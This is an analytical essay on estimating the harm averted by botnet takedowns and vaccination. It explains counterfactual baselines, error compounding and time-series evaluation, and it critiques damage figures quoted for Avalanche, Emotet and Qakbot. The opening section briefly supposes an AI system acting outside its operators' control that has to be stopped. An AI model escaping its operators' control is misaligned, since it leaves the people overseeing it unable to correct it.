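# Estimating the harm averted by botnet takedowns, vaccination and other preventive interventions

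## What averted harm is and why it has to be estimated

Averted harm is the harm that would have occurred without an intervention minus the harm that did occur. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many deaths a vaccination campaign prevented. Police forces and security companies use it to justify takedowns, which are operations that cut a criminal online service off from its servers, domains or operators. It would also matter to anyone who had to stop an AI system that was acting outside its operators' control and then justify the expense.

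The effort that goes into such work is easy to see. In July 2025, some 200 police officers took part in an operation across 19 countries against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that knocks websites offline, and searched 24 houses, according to *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the threat assessment by Europol, the EU police agency. The benefit was that some websites stayed up on days when they would otherwise have gone down. No log records those days, so anyone who wants to weigh the benefit against the effort has to estimate it.

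### The world nobody observes

In statistics, the counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* illustrates it with the sentence "Bringing an umbrella prevented me from getting wet". This can mean that the speaker would certainly have got wet without the umbrella, or only that the speaker would have been more likely to. Claims about takedowns nearly always have the second, weaker meaning. Nobody can identify the companies that a takedown saved from attack, so an analyst can at most defend the claim that fewer companies were attacked than would have been otherwise.

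Written out, the definition is a sum over time:

averted harm = Σₜ [H₀(t) − H₁(t)]

Here H₀(t) is the harm that would have occurred in week t without the intervention, and H₁(t) is the observed harm in that week. The sum matters because the difference in a single week can be misleading. If a takedown in December leads attackers to wait until January, the difference is positive in December and negative in January, and an analyst who stops counting at New Year will mistake delayed harm for averted harm.

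*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) states this definition formally for vaccination. It takes the average risk of having had the outcome by time t under a lower, hypothetical vaccination coverage, subtracts the average risk under the population's actual coverage, and multiplies the difference by the size of the population. Setting the hypothetical coverage to zero gives the number of infections or deaths that the whole programme averted. Because the risks are cumulative, the result equals the sum of the weekly differences up to time t.

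Analysts can count H₁, though imperfectly, since many victims of online crime never report it, but they have to estimate H₀. *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains that nobody can calculate a counterfactual outcome from observed data alone. Even with better records of what happened, analysts need some assumption about what would have happened. Jia and colleagues note that a direct estimate would require at least two groups that do not mix, one under each policy, and that most empirical studies have only one. Cybercrime researchers are probably worse off, because criminals in one country attack victims in any other, which makes an unaffected comparison group hard to find.

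### What a takedown interrupts

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely. The operator infects other people's machines with malicious software, for instance through a fake browser update or an email attachment. Usually, each infected machine then contacts a control server and waits for instructions, such as to send spam, record passwords or download another program. The owners typically don't know their machines are infected, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* notes of one such network.

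Much of the harm from a botnet comes from what its operator sells. Smokeloader, a botnet that police disrupted in 2025, ran as a pay-per-install service in which customers paid to have their own software placed on machines the operator had already infected. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting* quotes Europol's list of what customers used the access for, including keylogging, webcam access, cryptocurrency mining and ransomware. Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, so a cheap infection can lead to a very expensive attack by someone other than the botnet's operator.

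This division of labour complicates the estimate because the gangs can keep operating after one supplier of access is shut down. Europol lists several other ways for them to get in, including phishing, unpatched software, rival access brokers and insiders. The takedown averts only the attacks that the gangs would not have carried out by another route.

*Marked for Disruption* (2021) lists several forms of takedown: infiltration of the botnet, disconnection by the internet provider that hosts it, arrest and seizure, and the sinkhole. A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that receives the infected machines' traffic in place of the criminals' server. For example, the police might seize the domain name that the machines look up and point it at a police computer. The machines keep calling in but no longer reach the criminals. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in a 2024 paper that this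 lets police log the machines' internet addresses, estimate the size and spread of the botnet, and notify victims.

Some botnets have no central server to replace. Sality, which dated from 2003, passed instructions from one infected machine to the next. The security company CrowdStrike led an operation against it in August 2026. According to the company's account, *Peer Pressure* (2026), each machine kept a list of reachable peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. CrowdStrike used those checks to replace the real peers on the lists with its sinkholes, which cut more than 15,000 machines off from the operator.

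A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), subscriptions start at a few dollars, or about $20 a month for unlimited use, a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes, and customers include teenagers disrupting online exams and gamers forcing opponents offline. Booters commonly send small requests to misconfigured computers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and those computers send much larger replies to the victim. Other attacks come from botnets. A booter attack usually does far less damage than a ransomware attack, but there are hundreds of thousands of them a year, and researchers can count them unusually well.

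### Four factors and how their errors multiply

The sum over weeks becomes manageable under some simplifying assumptions. If harm would have continued at a steady rate, if each event costs about the same, and if the intervention removes a constant share of events for a fixed period, the sum reduces to a product:

averted harm = baseline rate × share suppressed × duration × unit loss

The baseline rate is the number of events expected per week without the intervention, and the unit loss is the money, deaths or other harm assigned to one event. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes vaccine studies that make a similar calculation. They multiply the daily or weekly gap in death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people by the number of vaccinated people still alive, then add up the results.

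Suppose criminals using a certain service carry out 100 attacks a week, and each attack costs its victim $10,000. A takedown suppresses 40% of the attacks for six weeks, after which they return to their old level. The takedown averts 40 attacks a week, or 240 in all, so the averted harm is $2.4 million. The number of attacks and the cost of each are invented, but the suppression and duration are realistic. Vu and colleagues found that after police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022, the global volume of denial-of-service attacks fell by 20–40%, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most.

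| Assumption changed | Attacks averted | Averted harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | $2.4 million |
| Share suppressed is 20% | 120 | $1.2 million |
| Effect lasts 12 weeks | 480 | $4.8 million |
| Unit loss is $5,000 | 240 | $1.2 million |
| All four factors halved | 30 | $150,000 |
| All four factors doubled | 1,920 | $38.4 million |

Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. The last two rows differ by a factor of 256, though no single input is off by more than a factor of two. Those rows are extremes, and independent errors partly cancel. If each factor has a typical error of a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the product is a factor of four, giving a range from $600,000 to $9.6 million. Learning the baseline rate exactly would only reduce that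 factor of four to about 3.3, so counting attacks more carefully improves the estimate only modestly while the unit loss remains a guess.

Errors in the factors can also be linked. An analyst who counts every trivial attack gets a high baseline rate, and multiplying it by the loss from a serious attack badly inflates the result. The first and last factors have to refer to the same kind of event. The share suppressed also has to be an average over the whole period. If suppression begins at 40% and falls in a straight line to zero over the six weeks, the average is 20% and the averted harm is $1.2 million, half of what a constant 40% would give.

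### Past damage, activity disrupted, averted harm and net benefit

Takedown announcements seldom include an estimate of averted harm. The Justice Department's statement on Sality, for example, has none. The announcements do include other numbers that a reader can easily mistake for such an estimate.

Past damage is the figure most commonly given in place of averted harm. In November 2026 police in nine countries acted against three malware kits, among them Gootloader, which criminals spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports the Justice Department's figure of about $28.8 million in losses from Gootloader since 2018. Those losses occurred before the police acted, so the takedown did not avert them. They average roughly $3.4 million a year. At that rate, a takedown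 would have to shut Gootloader down completely for more than eight years to avert $28.8 million, and a complete shutdown of six weeks would avert about $400,000. The same caution applies to the much larger sums quoted for the Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot botnets.

Even a past loss depends on how one values it. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency by swapping the wallet addresses that victims copied. Had the operator never spent the coins, they would have been worth about $1.35 million at their peak in January 2025. Past damage can inform estimates of the baseline rate and the unit loss, but not of the share suppressed or the duration, the two factors that describe what the takedown did.

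Activity disrupted is the number of servers seized, domains blocked and machines cut off. Officials can verify these counts on the day, which is presumably why press releases lead with them. Three rounds of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the malware that lets ransomware gangs in, show how little the counts reveal about harm. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that the November 2025 round took down 1,025 servers and 20 domains. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) gives totals of 326 servers and 142 domains for June 2026, and Otto gives 235 servers and 257 domains for November 2026. The first round was the largest by servers and the smallest by domains, while the last was the smallest by servers and the largest by domains. Neither ranking shows which round spared more victims.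 StealC, a password-stealing program targeted in June 2026, was targeted again that November, when investigators dismantled another 102 servers tied to it.

Counts of infected machines can also mislead. CircleID reports that more than 11 million internet addresses had links to Sality over its lifetime and that it controlled as many as a million machines at its peak. About 15,000 were still connected at the time of the takedown, so an analyst who used the peak figure would overstate the number of machines cut off more than sixtyfold. CrowdStrike warns that malware already installed on a machine stays active until someone removes it. A program that swaps wallet addresses may well keep doing so without further orders. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* adds that the operator remains at large and could try to rebuild. An operation against the group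 NoName057(16) disrupted more than 100 servers, but Europol reports that the group's activity soon resumed after an initial fall.

*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, offers a framework for grading interventions by their severity, scope, longevity and reversibility, and signalling value. The framework is meant to keep officials from equating publicity with impact. Longevity corresponds closely to the duration factor. Signalling, the effect on how safe criminals believe they are, has no separate place in the formula and counts only so far as it reduces later attacks. These grades help in comparing operations, but they do not provide an estimate of attacks prevented or dollars saved.

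That number is averted harm, and the field has no agreed way of reporting it. The Carnegie Endowment found no standard measure of a takedown's effectiveness, but named several candidates, including hours of downtime, dollar losses and victimisations prevented. It judged that the downtime "likely spares many more potential victims from attacks" even when a group rebuilds quickly. This is plausible, but it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

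Net benefit is averted harm minus the costs of the intervention. In the invented case, an operation costing $1 million leaves a net benefit of $1.4 million. If the takedown instead suppressed 20% of attacks for three weeks, it averted $600,000, a net loss of $400,000, even though the servers seized and the past damage would be the same. Staff time and equipment are the simpler costs. The Carnegie Endowment also raises the intelligence that investigators give up when they reveal what they know, the chance that the public grows careless about patching, and the possibility that criminals will target poorer countries with weaker defences. Attacks that move abroad belong in H₁, and an analyst who counts only domestic victims will wrongly count their harm as averted.

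## What the damage figures for Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot measure

An estimate of averted harm starts from the baseline rate, and the obvious source for one is the damage total that police announce with a takedown. For Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot, these totals range from €6 million to $2.5 billion. Like the total for Gootloader, they all describe past losses. They can still help set a baseline, but only once we know which country, years and kind of loss each one covers.

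### Avalanche: crime reports and a worldwide estimate

Avalanche was a network of servers that criminals used to run malware out of reach of the police. About 20 botnets depended on it, and it relayed stolen bank passwords to the thieves through layers of machines. On 30 November 2016, after a German investigation of more than four years, police acted against it in ten countries. Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017) lists five arrests, 37 searches and 39 seized servers, and hosting providers took another 221 offline.

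Police and their partners also pointed more than 800,000 domains at sinkholes, but that total depends mostly on how many domain names the malware could generate. The malware computed long lists of names by formula, and its operators could regain contact with infected computers by registering one of them. Defenders therefore worked out the names for the coming year and had registries seize or block them, including names that nobody had registered yet.

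The €6 million figure in Staatsanwaltschaft Verden's *AVALANCHE, eine der weltweit größten Infrastrukturen zum Einsatz von Botnetzen* (2016) is the total loss from 1,336 offences that victims had reported. That averages about €4,500 per offence, whereas the same announcement gives an average loss of more than €5,000 per bank customer, perhaps because some of the offences were failed attempts. The prosecutors in charge of the case stressed that the total covers only victims in Germany and that the damage there was probably far higher. Eurojust describes the figure as damage from attacks on online banking, so it probably excludes losses from the ransomware that had started the investigation in 2012.

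Eurojust put worldwide losses from Avalanche in the hundreds of millions of euros, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation* put them in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Both agencies said that exact calculations were difficult because so many kinds of malware used the network, and neither published a method. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, since the agencies gave the same range in different currencies.

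A rough calculation can test whether the German and worldwide figures fit together. The prosecutors counted more than 50,000 infected computers in Germany, and the American estimate was up to 500,000 worldwide on any day, so Germany had about a tenth of them. If the reported loss per computer had been the same everywhere, the worldwide total would be around €60 million. Even €200 million would be more than three times that, and the difference would have to come from unreported thefts, ransomware, or larger losses abroad. This may well be what happened, but the agencies published nothing to confirm it.

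### Why a protected address is not an averted harm

Avalanche left an unusually long record of infected machines. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that runs sinkholes, published the daily counts in *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018). About 100,000 different internet addresses contacted the sinkholes each day in the first year, and about 1.3 million did in the second. The daily count passed 2 million in August 2018 and was about 1.6 million in December 2018.

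Almost all of the increase came from counting more botnets. In 2016 the police left out Andromeda, a botnet that could install some 80 other kinds of malware, because an investigation into it was still running. They added it a year later, and Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) reports that about 2 million Andromeda addresses appeared in the first 48 hours. The rise in August 2018 followed the purchase of a single Russian domain that many infected machines were still trying to reach, which allowed Shadowserver to see machines that were already infected.

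Shadowserver calls the 1.6 million addresses "protected from criminal control", which is right in the narrow sense that the operators can no longer send those machines orders. But the takedown averted harm only where the operators would have used a machine to hurt someone. The German figures suggest that this was fairly rare for any one computer. Prosecutors had 1,336 reported offences, and more than 50,000 computers were infected at a time, which gives fewer than three offences per hundred computers. Many victims never reported a theft, which lowers this ratio, but the offences built up over a longer period in which many more than 50,000 computers must have been part of the network, which raises it.

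The number of addresses also differs from the number of computers. In a later affidavit on Qakbot (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), an FBI agent explained that a home router can put a desktop, a tablet and a phone behind one address. Address counts can be too high as well, since many providers give a customer a new address from time to time, and one infected laptop can then appear as several. Adding up the daily counts would inflate the total much more, because a machine that stays infected for a year would count 365 times.

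A machine stays in the count until its owner removes the malware, so the count falls when the clean-up goes well. eco's *Avalanche Botnet Continues to Make Online Banking Unsafe* (2017) describes thousands of German computers still infected more than three months after the takedown, with most users ignoring their providers' warnings. Shadowserver also found the clean-up of Andromeda disappointingly slow. If every owner had removed the malware in the first week, the number of protected addresses would have fallen to nearly zero, even though the owners would have been safer than any sinkhole could make them.

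To estimate averted harm from the series, an analyst would also need the chance that an infected machine leads to a loss in a given week and the average size of that loss, and Shadowserver's data contain neither. The data do show how many machines criminals could regain control of if the sinkholes lapsed, which is a good reason to keep the sinkholes running.

### Emotet: from €14.5 million to $2.5 billion

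Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank passwords. It spread through emails with infected Word documents, and its operators later made money by selling access to infected machines. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names the TrickBot and Ryuk groups among those that benefited. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet's several hundred servers. They used its update mechanism to send infected machines a file that replaced the criminals' list of servers with a list of police-run servers. The operators later rebuilt the botnet.

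The best-known number from the operation is 1.6 million infected computers. FBI agent Newman (2021) explained in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that this figure covers computers that were infected at any point between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021, even if the infection began earlier. Dividing the figure by the 42 weeks in that window would therefore not give the number of new infections per week.

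The police also reached far fewer than 1.6 million computers at first. More than 45,000 of the computers appeared to be in the United States, and about 2,000 of those, or some 4%, had received the police file by 19 February. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get the file, and some owners had presumably removed the malware by then. Seizing the servers may have cut off many of the computers that did not receive the file. Still, multiplying 1.6 million by a loss per computer includes many machines that the takedown may not have helped.

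The loss figures differ far more than the counts of machines. German police put the damage in Germany at €14.5 million at least, according to Euronews' *Emotet*. That figure includes damage from other malware that Emotet had downloaded, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide in its headline, but quotes the acting deputy attorney general as saying millions. An FBI official later suggested to reporters that Emotet had cost American victims alone hundreds of millions, according to CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops’ hacking in Emotet disruption*. The only loss in Newman's sworn statement is the $1.4 million that a 2017 infection cost a school district in North Carolina.

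The largest estimate, $2.5 billion, came from Ukraine. iTnews' *Police take over global Emotet infrastructure* attributes it to Serhiy Kropyva, a deputy head of the Ukrainian cyberpolice, who described it as losses to private and public institutions in Europe and the United States. UNIAN's *Transnational hacker group exposed in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's prosecutor general gave the same sum as damage to foreign banks by a group active since 2014. These descriptions cover different losses. If the banks alone lost $2.5 billion, the ransoms and clean-up costs of schools, hospitals and town halls would be additional. Neither official explained how the figure was calculated.

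Euronews converts $2.5 billion to nearly €2.1 billion, about 145 times the German figure. The two figures are compatible because the German one covers a single country and €14.5 million was a minimum. The American figures are harder to reconcile. The United States had less than 3% of the infected computers during the period the FBI counted. If those computers accounted for even $200 million of damage and the rest of the world lost as much per computer, the worldwide total would be about $7 billion, nearly three times the Ukrainian estimate. Either an infection cost far more in the United States than elsewhere, or the official was including a longer period or more kinds of losses than the computer count covers.

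### How "up to $1 million" became an average

Another widely quoted Emotet figure, $1 million per incident, could be more useful than the totals because it looks like a unit loss. It comes from *TA18-201A* (2018), an alert from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team. According to the alert, Emotet infections had cost state, local, tribal and territorial governments "up to $1 million per incident to remediate". The alert contains no method, number of incidents or average.

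The qualifier "up to" remained in use for a while. The MS-ISAC (2018), which helps American state and local governments with computer security and had done the analysis behind the alert, repeated it that December. So did the health department's security centre, HC3, though its *Emotet Trojan Malware* (2018) applies the figure to organisations in general, including private companies. The Justice Department's 2021 announcement of the takedown also kept the original wording.

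Journalists then dropped it. iTnews reported a cost of $1 million per incident, and CyberScoop reported an average of $1 million, adding that officials "were not more specific in how they came up with that figure". Two years later the CyberScoop reporter, Lyngaas, by then at CNN, again gave the cost as $1 million per incident in *FBI steps up search for members of cybercrime group*. The original alert supports none of these versions.

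Suppose nine incidents in ten cost $50,000 to clean up and the tenth costs $1 million. "Up to $1 million" is then true, but the average is $145,000, so an analyst who uses $1 million for every incident overstates the total almost sevenfold. The $1 million isn't a dependable maximum either. The North Carolina school district lost $1.4 million the year before the alert came out, though some of that may not have been for clean-up.

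### Qakbot: $58 million in ransoms

Like Emotet, Qakbot spread by email, and its operators sold access to ransomware gangs. In August 2023 the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to servers it controlled, which instructed the infected machines to download an uninstaller. Investigators identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The money came from earlier crimes. Returning it compensates past victims, but the amount doesn't measure the attacks that the takedown prevented.

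Even the 700,000 figure for Qakbot has two possible meanings. The search warrant affidavit counts computers with an active infection between September 2022 and mid-June 2023. Shadowserver's *Takedowns*, which draws on data from the FBI, describes a criminal database of over 700,000 infections between July 2019 and August 2023. Spread evenly, the same total would mean about 74,000 machines a month over the shorter period and 14,000 over the longer one.

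The U.S. Department of Justice issued two versions of *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, one from Washington and one from the federal prosecutors in Los Angeles. Both have a headline about hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, but only the Los Angeles version includes the ransom total: between October 2021 and April 2023, Qakbot's administrators received fees "corresponding to approximately $58 million in ransoms paid by victims".

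The $58 million is what victims paid to ransomware gangs, which passed part of it to Qakbot as a fee. The victims' losses also included downtime and repairs, which can cost much more than the ransom. One company in the search-warrant affidavit paid about $3 million and reported losses of more than $10 million. Within a day or so, news reports blurred the distinction between ransom payments and losses. Greenberg (2023), in *FBI-Led Global Effort Takes Down Massive Qakbot Botnet*, called the $58 million damages, and CyberScoop's *FBI, DOJ disrupt massive Qakbot botnet connected to millions of dollars* (2023) reported nearly $60 million in losses.

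In the same affidavit, sworn eight days before the announcement, the FBI assessed the losses of the victims it had identified as "in the tens of millions of dollars". The headline figure of hundreds of millions could be ten or more times higher. One likely reason is that it covers a longer period, since CBS News reported it as the likely damage over Qakbot's whole existence. Another is that the affidavit had to rely on identified victims, but the headline figure could include an allowance for others.

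### Crediting a ransomware loss to the botnet that sold the access

Finding Qakbot on a victim's network doesn't prove that the ransomware gang got in that way, so the criminals' own accounts are valuable evidence. On an administrator's computer, FBI agents found a file called "payments.txt" that listed ransomware victims, the gangs that had attacked them, the dates, and the bitcoin paid to Qakbot for each. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) describes how agents checked the list against chat messages, payment records and reports from victims. For example, a technology company in Colorado had told the FBI that the Black Basta gang attacked it in February 2023 and that it paid $5 million, about 199 bitcoin, in mid-March. The file lists a fee of 17.976 bitcoin for that company on 20 March, or 9% of the ransom.

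Tracing payments without the list would have led to mistakes, because Black Basta sometimes paid the fee for one victim out of another victim's ransom. For example, the fee for a music company in Tennessee came from a payment by a media company in Missouri. An investigator with only the payment records might have attributed the wrong attack to Qakbot.

Few botnets leave such records, and even these are incomplete. Qakbot's operators took their fee from the ransom, so a company that refused to pay and spent months rebuilding its systems would not normally appear in the records. Bank fraud and stolen passwords are also missing. For cases outside the records, the authorities depend on victims. The U.S. Department of Justice uses its *Qakbot Resources* page to ask them for the suspected date of infection, the type of ransomware, and the address, amount and date of any payment. According to Euro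 Security's *BKA* (2025), German police were still identifying companies that had suffered a ransomware attack after a Qakbot infection in May 2025, almost two years after the takedown.

Once the link is clear, an evaluator must still decide how much of the loss to assign to the botnet. One option is to count only Qakbot's fee. This was often 10% of the ransom, but in one deal in September 2022 Black Basta deducted 12% and split the rest evenly, which left Qakbot with 63.14 of 143.5 bitcoin, or 44%. In an earlier case Qakbot received $48,000 of roughly $100,000. At these rates, the fees on $58 million in ransoms would be between about $6 million and $28 million. But the fee is only the price of access, and the victim's loss is the same however the criminals divide the ransom.

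The full loss from every attack that came through Qakbot is the better baseline rate. Some of the gangs behind those attacks would have found another way in without Qakbot, but the formula already accounts for this in the share suppressed. Halving the baseline for the same reason would subtract the same attacks twice.

Full losses can't be added up across botnets, however. Suppose that Emotet infects a hospital and installs TrickBot, that TrickBot's operators let in the Ryuk gang, and that the hospital loses $10 million. Removing any one of the three might have prevented the attack, so the baseline for each takedown can reasonably include the full $10 million. Adding the three baselines would then count the loss as $30 million. The Avalanche figures could also count damage twice, because losses from banking malware that ran on Avalanche could appear in the totals for both the malware and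 the network.

### From a total to a baseline rate

Set side by side, the announced figures turn out to have very little in common.

| Figure | Place | Period | Loss counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche, €6 million | Germany | Not stated, 2009 at the earliest | Online banking attacks | 1,336 reported offences |
| Avalanche, hundreds of millions | World | Since 2009 or 2010 | All malware on the network | Estimate, no method given |
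| Emotet, €14.5 million | Germany | Not stated | Emotet and malware it downloaded | Minimum, no method given |
| Emotet, hundreds of millions of dollars | World, or United States alone | Not stated | Not specified | Estimate, no method given |
| Emotet, $2.5 billion | Europe and United States | Since 2014 | Losses of banks, or of institutions generally | Estimate, no method given |
| Qakbot, $58 million | World | October 2021 to April 2023 | Ransoms paid | Criminals' own records |
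| Qakbot, hundreds of millions of dollars | World | Whole existence | Not specified | Estimate, no method given |

The smaller sums mostly come from recorded cases in one country or over a short period. The larger ones cover the world over many years and include a guess at unrecorded cases. Much of the gap between €6 million and $2.5 billion therefore reflects what the officials chose to count, so the gap doesn't mean that Emotet was hundreds of times more harmful than Avalanche.

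A baseline rate can be calculated only from losses over a known period, and of these figures only the $58 million covers one. Over 19 months it comes to about $3 million a month, or $37 million a year. A takedown that stopped all these payments for a year would avert about $37 million in ransoms, along with the other losses from the same attacks. Greenberg describes Qakbot as more than 15 years old, and over 15 years the headline figure of "hundreds of millions" could mean anything from $13 million a year (if the total was $200 million) to $60 million a year (if it was $900 million).

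The rate of ransom payments is more certain in dollars than in number of attacks. Greenberg mentions about 40 ransomware attacks, apparently over Qakbot's whole history, while the FBI had identified hundreds of victims of malware that Qakbot delivered. If 40 attacks had produced the $58 million, there would have been one every two weeks, with an average ransom of $1.45 million. If 200 victims had paid, there would have been one every three days, with an average ransom of $290,000. Both versions give the same yearly total, but combining the number of attacks from one with the average ransom from the other would give a wrong total.

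For Avalanche, even the yearly total is uncertain, because the prosecutors didn't say when the 1,336 offences took place. If the reports go back to 2009, there were about 170 offences and roughly €750,000 in losses a year. If they go back only to the start of the investigation in 2012, both numbers double. Correcting for unreported thefts would raise them again, but the prosecutors did not try to estimate by how much.

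A long average can also be out of date by the time of the takedown. Greenberg cites Symantec researchers who saw Qakbot activity surge from the beginning of 2023 until June. The FBI's ransom total stops in April and the takedown came at the end of August, so the average of $3 million a month may have been too low for the spring and too high for the weeks just before the takedown.

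## Estimating from attack records what would have happened without the takedown

Averted harm depends on what would have happened without the takedown, which a baseline rate from past attacks may not predict. For example, an analyst who assumed that Qakbot's high activity in spring 2023 would have continued into the autumn could credit the August takedown with a decline that had already begun.

A better projection starts from weekly counts of attacks, spam or infected machines. The simplest design compares the counts before and after a takedown. An interrupted time series also accounts for the earlier trend and the time of year. A stronger design adds a comparison group, such as a country or a type of attack that the takedown should not have affected.

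### Before and after

In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) compared average daily traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers in the 30 days before and after the seizure. Far fewer requests went to the misconfigured computers that booters use to amplify their attacks. At the exchange, requests to one kind, memcached servers, fell by more than three quarters. However, the number of systems under attack did not fall significantly.

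This design assumes that attacks would have stayed at their previous level without the takedown. That assumption is hard to defend around Christmas, because police often act just before the holidays in expectation of more gaming, and so more attacks. If attacks would otherwise have risen by a third and the takedown cut them by a quarter, the counts before and after would be the same, and the estimated effect would be zero.

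Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), studied the same seizure with a model that adjusted for seasonal effects. They found a 32% fall that lasted ten weeks, and they suggest that Kopp's team saw less because it ignored those effects. The two teams also measured different things. Collier and colleagues used honeypots, decoy computers that pose as misconfigured ones and record the requests they receive. Kopp and colleagues also saw requests fall, but at the victims' end they counted only attacks above one gigabit per second from more than ten computers, a filter that removed 78% of the destinations. Smaller booter attacks could have become rarer without affecting that count.

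### Projecting the trend and the season

An interrupted time series replaces the constant level with a projection. Booter researchers typically fit a model of this form:

ln(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + s(month) + β·D(t)

Here a sets the starting level, b is the weekly growth, and s adjusts for the time of year. D(t) equals 1 in the weeks when the takedown may have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far attacks in those weeks departed from the projection. Because the model is logarithmic, the proportional change is exp(β) − 1, so a β of −0.5 means a 39% fall. Attacks come in bursts, which makes weekly counts vary more than they would if attacks were independent random events. Researchers therefore use negative binomial regression, which allows for the extra variation.

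Collier and colleagues say the design requires enough earlier weeks to establish a clear pattern and an effect that begins promptly at a known date. It also requires that nothing missing from the model caused the change. This last condition is the hardest to check. For example, if booters switched to an attack method that the honeypots don't imitate, the counts would fall even though the attacks continued.

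The analyst also has to choose the weeks in which D equals 1. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the projection, found five, and matched them to police actions and court cases. About a dozen such events occurred in the three years they modelled, so a drop could easily have fallen near one by chance. Vu and colleagues started from known takedown dates but tried different start and end points and kept the ones that fitted. Both procedures tend to select the weeks with the lowest counts, which makes a fall look larger and more certain than it would over a period fixed in advance.

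### Spam after twelve botnet takedowns

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) applied a related method to 12 takedowns between 2008 and 2013. Its counts came from a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used, so everything arriving there was spam. Over ten years the trap received 127 billion messages from 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider and week, the researchers divided the number of the provider's addresses that sent spam by its number of customers.

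Their model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each week's value mainly from the week before. For one takedown it looks like this:

ln W(t) = c·ln W(t−1) + other factors + β₀B₀(t) + β₁B₁(t) + … + β₆B₆(t) + error

W is the number of spam-sending addresses per customer, and c is close to 1. The other factors include national income and the provider's position in the network. Bⱼ(t) equals 1 if the takedown happened j weeks before week t, and 0 otherwise. Each β therefore measures how far one week departed from the prediction based on the previous week.

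These departures compound, so the cumulative effect is exp(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1. If spam sources fall by 20% in the week of the takedown and rise by 25% the week after, they are back where they started and the cumulative effect is zero, even though the takedown averted a week of spam from a fifth of the sources. The formula gives only the gap at the end of the period, but an estimate of averted harm would have to add up the gaps throughout it.

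| Takedown | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, December 2009 | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, October 2010 | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | −7.3% | +13.8% |
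| Kelihos, September 2011 | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant, April 2012 | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, July 2012 | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Spam sources fell in the first week after six of the 12 takedowns, but were still down after six weeks only for Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock. Police physically seized servers in the Bredolab and Rustock cases, though two cases are too few to show that seizure works better. The Bredolab figure includes the effect of the voluntary closure of Spamit.com, a spam business, four weeks earlier, because the model cannot separate events less than six weeks apart. For the same reason, the Coreflood figure includes the effect of Rustock, and the Grum figure includes that of Hermes-Carberp.

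Taken literally, these estimates imply that most of these takedowns made spam worse. If the number of spam sources after the McColo takedown moved in a straight line from 17.4% below the projection to 44.6% above it, the average was about 14% above the projection, and the estimated averted harm was negative.

A takedown could in principle have that effect, because an operator who loses machines has a reason to infect new ones and may infect more than before. Mariposa's operators regained control of their botnet and used it to attack internet providers. Results also differed by region, which led Edwards and colleagues to suggest that botnets may migrate. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, for example, spam sources had declined in South America but increased in the rest of the world.

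But it is hard to believe that a takedown caused a rise as large as the one after Virut. If every customer of a closed botnet moved to a rival, spam would only return to its old level. A rise of 113.8% means the extra spam sources outnumbered all the sources the model expected worldwide. The takedown could have caused this only if it had led someone to infect all those machines within six weeks.

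Much of the rise probably had other causes. Spam counts were extremely erratic. At one Pakistani provider, the share of customers sending spam rose more than 800-fold in one week of April 2011, the month of the Coreflood takedown. The model has no terms for the time of year and no comparison group, so anything that raised spam worldwide in those weeks counts as an effect of the takedown. It also appears to treat each provider as independent evidence, although one new spam campaign can raise the counts at many of them. That would make coincidences look statistically significant.

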